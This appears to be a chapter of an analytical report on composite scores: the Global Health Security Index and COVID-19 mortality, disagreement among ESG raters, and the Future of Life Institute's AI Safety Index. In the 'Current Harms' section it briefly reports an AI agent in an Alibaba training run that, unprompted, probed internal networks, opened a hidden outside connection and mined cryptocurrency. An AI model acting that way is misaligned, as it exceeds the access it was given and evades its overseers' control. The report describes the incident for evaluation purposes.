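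Reported deaths are a poor test, though, because countries that are good at detecting a disease also find more of the deaths it causes. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that countries with weak testing and surveillance commonly undercounted COVID-19 deaths by a factor of 50 to 100. Richer countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people.

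The date of the comparison also mattered. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55).

Ledesma and colleagues tried to deal with both undercounting and age in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, for 2020 and 2021. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at American rates:

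$$\text{mortality ratio} = \frac{\text{excess deaths}}{u_1p_1 + u_2p_2 + \dots + u_np_n}$$

Here $u_i$ is the COVID-19 death rate in age group $i$ in the United States, and $p_i$ is the number of people in that age group in the country being compared. A ratio of 2 means the country had twice as many deaths as it would have had at American rates.

Before the adjustment for age, index scores had a weak positive correlation with excess deaths (0.11), which could easily have been due to chance. After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39. When income per person was taken into account, each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The main analysis used the index's 2021 edition, which came out during the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

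The result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their original death estimates, which came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. Each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.07 higher using the WHO's estimates and 0.01 higher using those of *The Economist*. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. Ledesma and colleagues point out that the other two models rely more on reported deaths, which would bring back some of the undercounting the team was trying to remove. This argument is reasonable, but the favourable result still depends on trusting one model over two others. The team also had a stake in the result, since it included two of the index's three leaders and two members of its expert panel.

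PHCC, a public health group in New Zealand, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries, after adjustment for age, but had no meaningful relationship with it on islands. Islands can close their borders more easily, and New Zealand did very well with a middling score.

### Capacity and the use of it

The index's makers reply to critics that it measures what a country is able to do, which doesn't predict what its leaders will choose to do. Ledesma and colleagues describe it as a measure of countries' "abilities or potential". The 2019 report had already warned, before the pandemic, that knowing the risks was not enough without political will. Ledesma and colleagues attribute the poor American response partly to states acting independently, early rules that delayed testing equipment, and mixed messages to the public, all of which can happen in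 a country with excellent laboratories.

The reply is weaker as a defence of how the makers presented the scores. They labelled the top 13 countries "most prepared", which most people would take as a forecast, and wrote in 2019 that they prioritised tested, working capabilities over capacity on paper. When the adjusted results favoured the index, they treated them as a successful prediction. They can't consistently count low mortality as evidence for the index without counting high mortality as evidence against it. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality* announced that the "vast majority" of well-prepared countries had lower death rates than less prepared ones, with the United States as an outlier. A correlation of −0.39 is weaker than that suggests.

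### Whether the total was at fault

The United States would also have ranked first under the geometric mean or the minimum. Its lowest domain score was 73.8, higher than any other country's lowest. Changing the weights would have made little difference either. Its weakest domain relative to other countries was the risk environment, where it tied for 19th, but that domain would have needed about 69 per cent of the weight before any country overtook it, assuming the other five kept their relative weights. A score profile would have misled people too, because the American profile looked good in almost every domain.

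The index included only limited measures of political leadership and public trust. One question on leadership was whether a president or minister had publicly committed in the past three years to supporting work on epidemics. This is a proxy that reveals little about how the same person would behave in a crisis. The measure of public confidence in government came from an existing index of democracy and carried only about 0.5 per cent of the total weight, if subindicators counted equally.

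Across all countries, though, combining everything in one number hid useful information. In the data that Ledesma and colleagues used, the risk environment domain had a correlation of −0.59 with the mortality ratio, and one item within it, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60. That item accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in the mortality ratio between countries, compared with 15 per cent for the whole index. The risk environment, which the experts had given the smallest weight of the six domains, was also the only one still associated with lower mortality under all three sets of death estimates.

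Nobody knew in 2019 which domain would matter most, and the next pandemic may be different, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the experts should simply have given the risk environment more weight. Scores for the risk environment also differed little between the countries at the centre of the argument. In 2019 New Zealand scored 77.2 and the United States 78.2.

### The 2021 edition

The makers revised the index during the pandemic. Rose (2021) and co-authors used excess deaths per person to test whether the first edition had included the right variables. When GHS Index (2022) announced the results, it listed sociopolitical factors first. The second edition, published in December 2021, had 171 questions, up from 140. According to GHS Index, the project's website, the new and revised questions covered topics including diseases that jump from animals to people, expanding testing quickly,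 financing and misinformation. The makers also added measures of trust in medical advice from governments and health workers, though Ledesma and colleagues found no clear relationship between trust in medical advice and mortality after allowing for income.

The United States ranked first again, with a score of 75.9. The questions had changed, so the fall from 83.5 doesn't show that the country had become less prepared. The website still presents the 2021 edition as the current one.

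COVID-19 barely tested the index's items on engineered and escaped pathogens. After allowing for income, Ledesma and colleagues found no clear relationship between mortality and scores for biosecurity, biosafety or oversight of dual-use research. This is not evidence that such precautions are useless. A laboratory that prevents an escape protects every country, and comparing national scores with national deaths cannot detect a benefit that all countries share.

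Researchers could properly test the rest of the index only after millions of people had died, and the result still depended on whether they counted reported or excess deaths, whose estimates they used and when they stopped counting. The dispute would have been easier to settle if the index's makers had named the outcome, data source and adjustments in October 2019, before anyone knew which choices would favour the index. People who publish readiness scores for other rare disasters, including those involving AI, could still name theirs in advance.

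## ESG ratings: environmental, social and governance qualities in one grade

Researchers could compare countries' pandemic readiness scores with COVID-19 deaths, but no single outcome shows whether a company deserved its ESG rating. Several firms rate the same companies, however, so researchers can compare their ratings. The raters disagree a great deal, mostly about things other than how much weight each subject should get.

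### What the ratings measure

An ESG rating grades a company on environmental matters such as emissions and water use, social matters such as working conditions, and governance matters such as how its board works and how it pays executives. The first raters appeared in the 1980s and sold their ratings mainly to specialised investors, including religious organisations. Large financial data companies later bought many of these raters.

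*The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (Pfaff and Utermarck, 2026) reports a survey of investors who belong to a capital markets trade association and together manage about $28 trillion. They subscribed to about six ESG providers each. Most used outside ratings to follow their investment mandates (rules on what a fund may hold) and to raise concerns with companies, and half used them to analyse credit and other risks. Almost all also produced their own ESG scores.

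Most ESG ratings measure how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks to its own finances, although the name suggests a judgement of how the company treats the world. Pfaff and Utermarck note that MSCI, one of the largest raters, describes its ratings as "not a general measure of corporate 'goodness'". A company can therefore get a good rating while doing harm that costs it nothing. An investor who takes a good rating as a sign that a company does little harm makes a mistake like that of BP's executives, who took a low injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe from explosions.

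### How much the raters disagree

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) obtained ratings and the indicators behind them from six raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. Their main analysis used data from 2014, when all six rated the same 924 companies. They put the ratings on a common scale with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

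The correlation between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.55 for the six raters, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions. Another rater scored some companies in Sustainalytics' top tenth below average.

Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99. Berg and colleagues calculated that figure for illustration by turning the letter grades in an older dataset into numbers. Credit raters have an easier task because they all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and they work from financial accounts that have become more standardised over a century.

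### Finding the source of the disagreement

Two raters can disagree because they include different subjects (scope divergence), measure the same subject differently (measurement divergence) or give subjects different weights (weight divergence). To separate these causes, Berg and colleagues first made the six rating systems comparable by grouping their indicators by subject, whatever the method behind them. The raters used 709 indicators in total, from 38 at Moody's to 282 at Refinitiv. Eleven indicators went under "water", for example, including one on recycling and another on managing shortages. The grouping produced 64 categories and left 94 indicators that had no counterpart at another rater.

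Only ten categories appeared in all six systems. Three raters had an indicator for toxic spills, one of the categories closest to the Texas City disaster.

Next, the researchers averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score, and used regression to estimate the rater's formula:

$$R_{fk} = \sum_j w_{kj}\,C_{fkj} + \text{error}, \qquad w_{kj} \ge 0$$

Here $R_{fk}$ is rater $k$'s rating of company $f$, $C_{fkj}$ is the rater's score for that company in category $j$, and $w_{kj}$ is the estimated weight the rater gives that category. These weighted sums explained 79 to 99 per cent of the variation in each rater's ratings. More flexible models fitted clearly better only for MSCI, which uses different weights for different industries.

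The estimated weights differed widely. KLD's three most important categories were climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. Three raters covered toxic spills, but for two of them the estimated weight was zero or nearly zero, although other categories, such as health and safety, may also have reflected major accidents.

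The last step splits the difference between raters $a$ and $b$ into three parts:

$$\text{scope} = \sum_{\text{only } a} w_aC_a - \sum_{\text{only } b} w_bC_b$$

$$\text{measurement} = \sum_{\text{both}} w^*(C_a - C_b)$$

$$\text{weight} = \sum_{\text{both}} \big[(w_a - w^*)C_a - (w_b - w^*)C_b\big]$$

The first formula covers categories that only one rater uses, and the other two cover categories that both use. The shared weights $w^*$ come from a regression on both raters' data together. Here is an invented example, with each weight in brackets after the mark:

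| | Labour practices | Water | Lobbying | Taxes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 80 (0.4) | 50 (0.4) | 70 (0.2) | not covered | 66 |
| Rater B | 50 (0.6) | 50 (0.2) | not covered | 40 (0.2) | 48 |

Suppose the shared weights are 0.5 for labour practices and 0.3 for water. Lobbying adds 14 points to A's rating and taxes add 8 to B's, so scope accounts for 6 points of the 18-point gap. The raters differ by 30 points on labour practices, which at a weight of 0.5 accounts for another 15 points. The difference in their weights narrows the gap by 3 points, because A gave the company a high mark on labour practices but puts less weight on them than B does.

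Berg and colleagues broke down the disagreement between raters for all 15 pairs. On average, measurement accounted for 56 per cent of it, scope for 38 per cent and weights for 6 per cent. KLD and MSCI, which had the same owner and probably similar data, differed mostly in scope (81 per cent). Moody's and Refinitiv differed mostly in measurement (79 per cent).

The split between scope and measurement depends partly on how broad the categories are. If the researchers had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between raters, and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. With a different set of 26 broader categories, measurement's share rose to 60 per cent. Under another statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little.

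Some of the disagreement was about plain facts. Whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board is a matter of public record, yet the correlation between raters on that question was only 0.59. Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores for lobbying were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

### The halo effect

The raters' weights differ widely but matter little, probably in part because a company that gets high marks from a rater in one category tends to get high marks in the others. If a company has high marks in everything, any set of weights will give it a high total. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories was enough to explain 75 per cent of the variation in the overall rating.

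Berg and colleagues tested whether a rater's general opinion of a company affected its marks on separate subjects, which is called the halo effect. A model that allowed each company to be better in some categories than in others explained 47 per cent of the variation in category scores. When they also allowed each rater to be generally more generous or harsher towards a particular company, the model explained 62 per cent, so the halo effect accounted for 15 per cent of the variation.

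A well-run company may do well on many subjects at once, but then all the raters should notice. The 15 per cent is the part that depends on who is rating. It could arise because raters assign each analyst a set of companies rather than a set of subjects, so one person's impression of a company affects all its marks. Some raters also give a low mark for any question a company leaves blank on a questionnaire, whatever the company actually does. Berg and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

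The halo effect is a problem for score profiles too. If a rater scores an AI company's work on catastrophic risk generously because they admire its work on privacy, the profile will show two good scores and readers will not see that the work on catastrophic risk is weaker. Having different people score each subject, without seeing the other scores, would reduce the effect.

### Separate grades do not produce agreement

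Raters agreed slightly less on environmental grades than on overall ratings, and much less on social and governance grades. The average correlation between raters was 0.54 for overall ratings, 0.53 for environmental grades, 0.42 for social grades and 0.30 for governance grades. Agreement was also lower on some narrower environmental subjects than on the environmental grade as a whole, with average correlations of 0.38 for energy and 0.36 for water.

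Averaging can increase agreement because errors partly cancel out. Suppose two raters each add up three equally weighted grades, and the correlation between them on each grade is 0.42, about the average for the three ESG parts. If the three grades measure unrelated things, the totals will also have a correlation of 0.42. If all three are noisy measures of a single quality, the correlation will rise to about 0.68. The actual correlation between overall ESG ratings is 0.54, which lies between the two.

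Composite scores have an advantage when their parts reflect one underlying quality, as several questions on an arithmetic test do. Fairness and pandemic risk are much less alike. Two raters might agree fairly well on an AI company's overall score and still disagree about its work on catastrophic risk. Publishing the component scores would let people see that disagreement, though it would not settle it.

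### Offsetting within a rating

Even if every rater used the same weighted average, a company could still offset a low score for dangerous factories with high scores elsewhere. Weights would then contribute nothing to raters' disagreement, so their small contribution to it does not show that offsetting is harmless.

The estimated formulas show how much a high score in one category can offset a low score in another. Sustainalytics gave supply chains a weight of 0.253 and health and safety a weight of 0.049. An improvement of one standard deviation in a company's supply chain score would therefore make up for a fall of about five standard deviations in its health and safety score.

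*The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ people, for an average of 40. The company could treat women worse and LGBTQ+ people slightly better and keep the same score. Most people would say that treating one group well does not entitle a company to mistreat another, but a weighted average allows it. Such a formula also determines how much more carbon dioxide a company could emit, with no change in its score, if it added a woman to its board.

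### How companies respond to ratings

Companies sometimes respond to a bad rating. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred American companies, taking advantage of KLD's decision to rate many more of them. Companies that received poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance, measured by toxic emissions, more than other companies did. The difference came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries and those with inexpensive ways to improve.

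Those ratings covered only the environment, so a company with a poor rating could not improve it by giving more to charity, as it might with an overall ESG rating. The study is therefore better evidence for separate grades than for composite scores.

Berg and colleagues argue that when raters disagree, companies receive mixed signals about what investors want and may invest too little in improving, since a better score from one rater need not bring a better score from another. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because their data cover ratings rather than companies' spending or conduct. Disagreement could also help, because a company that learns to exploit one rater's formula may gain little with the other five.

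Tying executives' pay to ESG measures strengthens the incentive, but it also introduces the problem from the multitask model, that people neglect whatever the bonus leaves out. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita examined chief executives' pay at the large American companies in the S&P 100 index. Slightly more than half of the companies used some ESG measure. These measures usually covered only a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups, and outsiders could rarely check whether an executive had earned the money. Bebchuk and Tallarita warned that such pay could leave employees, customers and others worse off overall.

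In *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (2023), Shira Cohen and colleagues found that more than 30 per cent of the listed companies they studied, across many countries, used ESG measures in executive pay by 2021. Adopting these measures was associated with improvements in important ESG outcomes, but not with better financial performance. Companies already planning to improve may have been more likely to adopt such pay, so the study does not show that the bonuses caused the improvements. It also does not show what happened to outcomes that nobody measured.

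### Whether the ratings are still useful

Three of the people who measured the disagreement think the ratings are worth keeping. Berg, Jay and colleagues treat each rating as a mixture of a company's true ESG performance (the signal) and random error (the noise). Noise makes any relationship between ratings and stock returns look weaker than it is:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \text{true effect} \times \frac{V(\text{signal})}{V(\text{signal}) + V(\text{noise})}$$

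The researchers predicted each rating from up to seven others, which keeps what the raters have in common and removes much of the noise. With this correction, the estimated effect on stock returns more than doubled and became statistically significant. They estimated that noise makes up more than 60 per cent of the total score. By the formula, the uncorrected estimate would then be less than 40 per cent of the true effect, which fits the increase they found.

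The method assumes that different raters make independent errors. If several raters believe the same misleading company report, the method treats their shared mistake as signal. A relationship with stock returns shows that the ratings contain information relevant to investors, which could be quite different from how much harm a company does.

Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose making all raters use one method. They expect that a single official rating would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage anyone from developing a better one. They also argue that no set of weights could represent everyone's values, and illustrate this with a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. Suppose three voters rank three issues as follows:

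| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Climate | Discrimination | Poverty |
| Voter 2 | Discrimination | Poverty | Climate |
| Voter 3 | Poverty | Climate | Discrimination |

Two of the three put climate above discrimination, two put discrimination above poverty, and two put poverty above climate, so majority voting gives no consistent order. Common weights are still possible, since governments set budgets despite the same difficulty, but whoever sets the weights has to favour some people's priorities over others'.

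They would rather have regulators standardise the facts that companies disclose and make raters explain their methods and report results under the same headings. Investors could then apply their own weights. Standard disclosure may reduce disagreement less than they hope, because more information can give raters more to interpret differently. Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022) that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more.

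### Replacing ESG with one measure

In July 2022 *The Economist* argued that ESG ratings were too noisy and that financial institutions should focus on the environment, or even on carbon emissions alone. Emissions can be measured in a clear unit, and a company rated only on emissions could not make up for pollution with good governance.

Berg, Jay and colleagues reply that emissions are harder to measure than they look. In data from Trucost, a widely used provider, about 80 per cent of the emissions figures for companies' own operations and purchased energy were estimates, as were about 95 per cent of those for supply chains. Accounting rules can also misstate a company's effect on emissions. If Amazon built a data centre near a small town that gets all its electricity from a hydroelectric plant, and bought the plant's whole output, the town would have to buy electricity from a coal plant.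 Amazon could report zero emissions for the site, even though its arrival caused the coal to be burned.

A broader objection is that some of the most important issues are hard to measure, and that this is a poor reason to ignore them. The same argument supports including catastrophic risk in AI indices despite the lack of data. But measuring several things does not require combining them into one score. An investor could use separate measures for emissions and discrimination without converting either into the other.

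### The European Union's rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) sets a general rule that raters should provide separate environmental, social and governance ratings instead of a single grade. They may sell a single grade if they publish the weight of each part and explain how they chose it. They must also give the result for each part, in a form that allows comparison, to their users and the companies they rate.

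Offsetting therefore remains legal, but a rater's customers can see when it happens. The public gets the weights but not necessarily the results. Raters must disclose the stated weight of each part, but not how much it actually influences the overall grade. Offsetting can also continue within each part, for example if a social rating combines factory safety with philanthropy, although customers get more detail there, including the main indicators and the weighting method.

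The law also bars authorities from interfering with the content or methods of ratings. Regulators can require a rater to explain how it measured something, but not to change its method. Differences in measurement and scope caused most of the disagreement that Berg and colleagues found, so raters may keep disagreeing about as much as before.

Raters must also tell users when a rating has changed because of a new method, and why. A new method can change ratings even when the companies have not changed. MSCI (2025) estimated that its planned 2026 model could change 9.5 per cent of its ratings of investment funds.

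The regulation began to apply on 2 July 2026. Detailed disclosure rules appeared in the EU's official journal only on 28 July, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026). On 13 August, the *List of registered ESG providers* (2026) from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, had 13 names, all registered under a lighter temporary regime for small providers. None of the six raters in the 2022 study was on the list. Larger raters already operating in the EU had until 2 November to apply for authorisation and could continue working while they waited for a decision.

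Early signs suggest that companies are complying. In its *Mandatory Regulatory Disclosure Policy* (2026), MSCI commits to giving users and rated companies its main indicators for each of the three parts, along with its weighting method. Fund managers that use their own ESG ratings in marketing must also make public disclosures, and M&G has set up a web page for this, *Proprietary ESG Ratings*. It is too early to know whether investors use the separate results or whether rated companies behave differently because of them. The European Commission must evaluate the law by January 2029, including whether letting raters choose their own methods has improved the quality of ratings.

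Britain is moving more slowly. Its financial regulator published rules on 3 November 2026, and raters will need authorisation from 29 June 2028, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026).

The European Union exempts non-profits from its rules on ESG ratings if they publish their ratings for free and for non-commercial purposes, and only encourages them to follow the transparency requirements. A law on AI ratings with the same exemption would not cover the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety and publishes the results for free.

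## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies on safety since late 2024. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. Each company's overall grade combines matters as different as privacy settings and plans for controlling machines smarter than people.

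The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to change how companies behave. Its two-page summary of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) says that competition may reward profit over safety, and that comparable grades put pressure on companies' reputations to favor safety. It therefore matters which kinds of work raise a grade, and by how much.

### How the institute grades companies

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and grouped them into six domains.

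| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety test results, privacy, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published policies for managing severe risks from a company's most capable models |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for keeping control of very advanced AI, safety research |
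| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Voluntary commitments, incident reports, positions on safety laws |

Most of the evidence comes from public sources, such as the technical documents that companies release with new models. The institute also sent each of the nine companies a 35-question survey, and five answered.

Seven outside experts, mostly academics who study AI, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The standards are absolute, so every company can fail. In Existential Safety, an A requires an evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards, and an F means a company has no credible strategy or is making a catastrophe more likely.

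The letters become numbers on the American grade-point scale, which runs from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. If $n$ reviewers give a company the grades $g_1, \dots, g_n$ in one domain, the two steps are

$$\text{domain score} = \frac{g_1 + \dots + g_n}{n}, \qquad \text{overall score} = \frac{d_1 + \dots + d_6}{6}$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_6$ are the six domain scores. Each domain has a sixth of the stated weight, however many indicators it contains. This helps Existential Safety. If all 37 indicators counted equally, that domain would carry 11 per cent of the weight and Information Sharing 27 per cent.

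| | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
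| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The report's text does not always match its table. According to the text, no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, but the highest grade in the table is a D+. OpenAI's overall grade is a C+ in the text and a C in the table. The calculations below use the grades in the table.

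### What the average hides

Anthropic has the best overall grade, a C+, despite its D+ in Existential Safety. If it had scored zero in that domain, its overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to about 2.4, which is still a C+ and the highest of the nine companies. A company with an A in the other five domains and an F in Existential Safety would get a B+.

The next table shows the ranking recalculated for this report from the institute's published letter grades. The institute publishes overall scores to two decimal places but only letters for the domains. It appears to round down, since OpenAI's 2.28 is graded C although a C+ is worth 2.3. An F can therefore stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7, which is why the averages here are lower than the published scores.

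| | Published score | Average of the six letter grades | Average without Existential Safety | Geometric mean | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.80 | 2.45 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 2.05 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.87 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0 | F |
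| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0 | F |

Removing Existential Safety leaves the order of the companies unchanged. Alibaba Cloud is ahead of Z.ai in both averages of letter grades, although Z.ai leads by 0.01 in the published scores. These two are so close that rounding could put either one first, but it could not change the order of any other pair.

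One reason is that the companies' grades vary less in Existential Safety than in any other domain. Six companies got an F in it, so the standard deviation of the grades is only about 0.57, compared with 0.90 to 1.04 in the other domains. The other reason is that companies with better grades in Existential Safety also tend to have better grades in the other five domains. The correlation between a company's Existential Safety grade and its average in those domains is 0.93.

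So the overall grade still largely shows which companies do better on existential safety, but it hides how badly they all do. The average grade in that domain is 0.40, less than half the average in the next-worst domain, and removing that domain would raise Anthropic's overall grade from a C+ to a B-.

Averaging also gives companies the same credit for the same grade improvement in any domain. Moving from a C to a C+ adds 0.3 to the domain score and 0.05 to the total. A company might earn that step in Information Sharing by publishing the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, which takes an afternoon, while the same step in Existential Safety might take years of research. Moving from an F to a D- adds more to the total, about 0.12, but the gain is the same whether the F is in Existential Safety or Governance.

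If each company's total were its lowest domain grade, it would equal its Existential Safety grade, since no company did worse in another domain. Anthropic and OpenAI would tie for first with a D+, Google DeepMind would come third with a D, and the other six would tie at F. The total would then clearly show how poorly companies did on existential safety, but it would no longer distinguish Meta, which has a safety framework and tests for dangerous capabilities, from Mistral, which has published neither. The geometric mean has the same drawback, because it would give those six companies a zero.

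### Severe risks in the other domains

The index also covers catastrophic risk in domains other than Existential Safety. Risk Assessment largely assesses whether companies test if their models could help someone build biological weapons or carry out major cyberattacks, or could do AI research on their own. Safety Frameworks covers what companies promise to do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Together with Existential Safety, these domains make up half the stated weight, a far larger share than the Global Health Security Index gave to engineered and escaped pathogens.

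Parts of the remaining domains are relevant too. Governance covers whether staff can safely report dangers, and Information Sharing covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge extreme risks. More than one-sixth of the index is therefore relevant to catastrophic risk.

The total can still give a misleading order among the weaker companies. In the three domains that deal mostly with severe risks, xAI's letter grades average 0.57, against 0.23 for both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Yet xAI ranks below both overall. It failed Current Harms, where reviewers criticised it because its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of children and other real people on a huge scale, while the two Chinese companies got a C-. That is a very good reason to mark xAI down. But someone who wanted to know which company does more about catastrophic risk would probably get the wrong answer from the overall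 ranking. (Only probably, because the rounding of the grades could account for the difference.)

The institute does a lot to stop readers from relying on the overall grade. It publishes every domain grade next to it. In its summary of the July 2026 edition, the institute names Existential Safety as the industry's weakest domain. In the summary of the December 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), it called the domain the sector's "core structural failure". Earlier editions received wide press coverage, and a journalist who read only the first few pages of these reports would have seen the warnings.

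### Scores inside the domains

Domain grades do not show when strong results offset weak ones within a domain. Four of the nine indicators in the Current Harms domain are themselves composite scores, each combining several tests of how a model behaves: HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM and a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The other five indicators are privacy, watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-made content), military use, past safety incidents, and whether outsiders can remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

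The Center for AI Safety's set of tests includes one that measures whether a model refuses virus questions whose answers could help someone start a pandemic. The Future of Life Institute reports the average of this test and five others, including ones for lying under pressure and overconfidence. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Dangerous virology questions | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
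| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 42.3 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 84.0 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 43.9 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 99.5 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100.0 | 69.3 |

OpenAI's model has a better average than xAI's, despite doing much worse on the virology questions, because it did better on other tests, such as honesty. If reviewers gave all nine indicators in Current Harms the same weight, the virology test would make up a sixth of a ninth of a sixth of the overall score, or about 0.3 per cent. Reviewers had the individual results and could give the virology test more weight, but nobody outside the panel knows whether they did.

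Even experts can easily miss a bad result inside a nested score. On HELM Safety, Google DeepMind's model scored 0.00 on a test of social discrimination but is listed with an average of 0.87 across five tests. The average should be 0.70. The other four tests average 0.87, so someone apparently left the zero out. There may have been a good reason, such as a technical fault in the test, but the institute's table gives none.

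The heading "Current Harms" also covers some evidence about loss of control. During a training run at Alibaba, an AI agent probed the company's internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency, all without being told to. The institute lists this as a safety incident under Current Harms. A reviewer credited Alibaba with handling it properly, and the company got its best grade in that category.

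Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can count both for and against a company. Under the indicator on safeguards it counts against, because anyone with the weights can remove the protections. Under privacy it counts in favour, because users can run the model on their own computers without sending anyone their data. It also counts in favour under Existential Safety, as a way of supporting outside researchers. Each judgement is reasonable on its own, but a reader cannot tell from the grades whether releasing weights helped or hurt a company overall.

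The Existential Safety grade can itself hide a missing plan. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for controlling the advanced AI they are trying to build. The three scored higher than the others only because they had done more safety research and given more support to outside researchers. The institute counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, compared with nine from Meta and none from four other companies. A company might need a great deal of research before it could write a credible plan. But giving a D+ to a company without one lets its research offset the missing plan, even in the domain that is supposed to expose that gap.

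### Whether the easy grades improved first

If companies were trying to raise their overall grade, they would probably improve first in the domains where good grades are easiest to get. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the next two editions allow a rough test of this. The table below shows the average letter grade, converted to numbers, for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which led in all three editions.

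| Domain | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Sharing | 3.23 | 2.90 | 2.90 | −0.33 |
| Current Harms | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.23 | −0.43 |
| Governance & Accountability | 2.13 | 2.23 | 2.23 | +0.10 |
| Risk Assessment | 2.00 | 2.77 | 2.30 | +0.30 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.77 | 2.30 | 2.33 | +0.57 |
| Existential Safety | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.20 | +0.63 |

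Grades fell in the two domains where the companies had started out best and rose most in Existential Safety, where they had started out worst. This is weak evidence against the idea that the index has encouraged its leading companies to collect easy marks. It is weak because OpenAI's move from an F to a D+ accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in Existential Safety, and a company that starts with an F can't get a lower grade.

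The measure also changed. The number of indicators rose from 33 to 35 and then 37. Companies' lobbying on safety laws counted under Governance in July 2025 and later under Information Sharing. The institute replaced some of the tests in Current Harms. In 2026 it added safety incidents and military use, which gave reviewers new reasons to mark companies down. The panel grew from six reviewers to eight, then shrank to seven, and only four people served on all three panels. With so few reviewers, one stricter newcomer can lower a company's grade even if the company hasn't changed.

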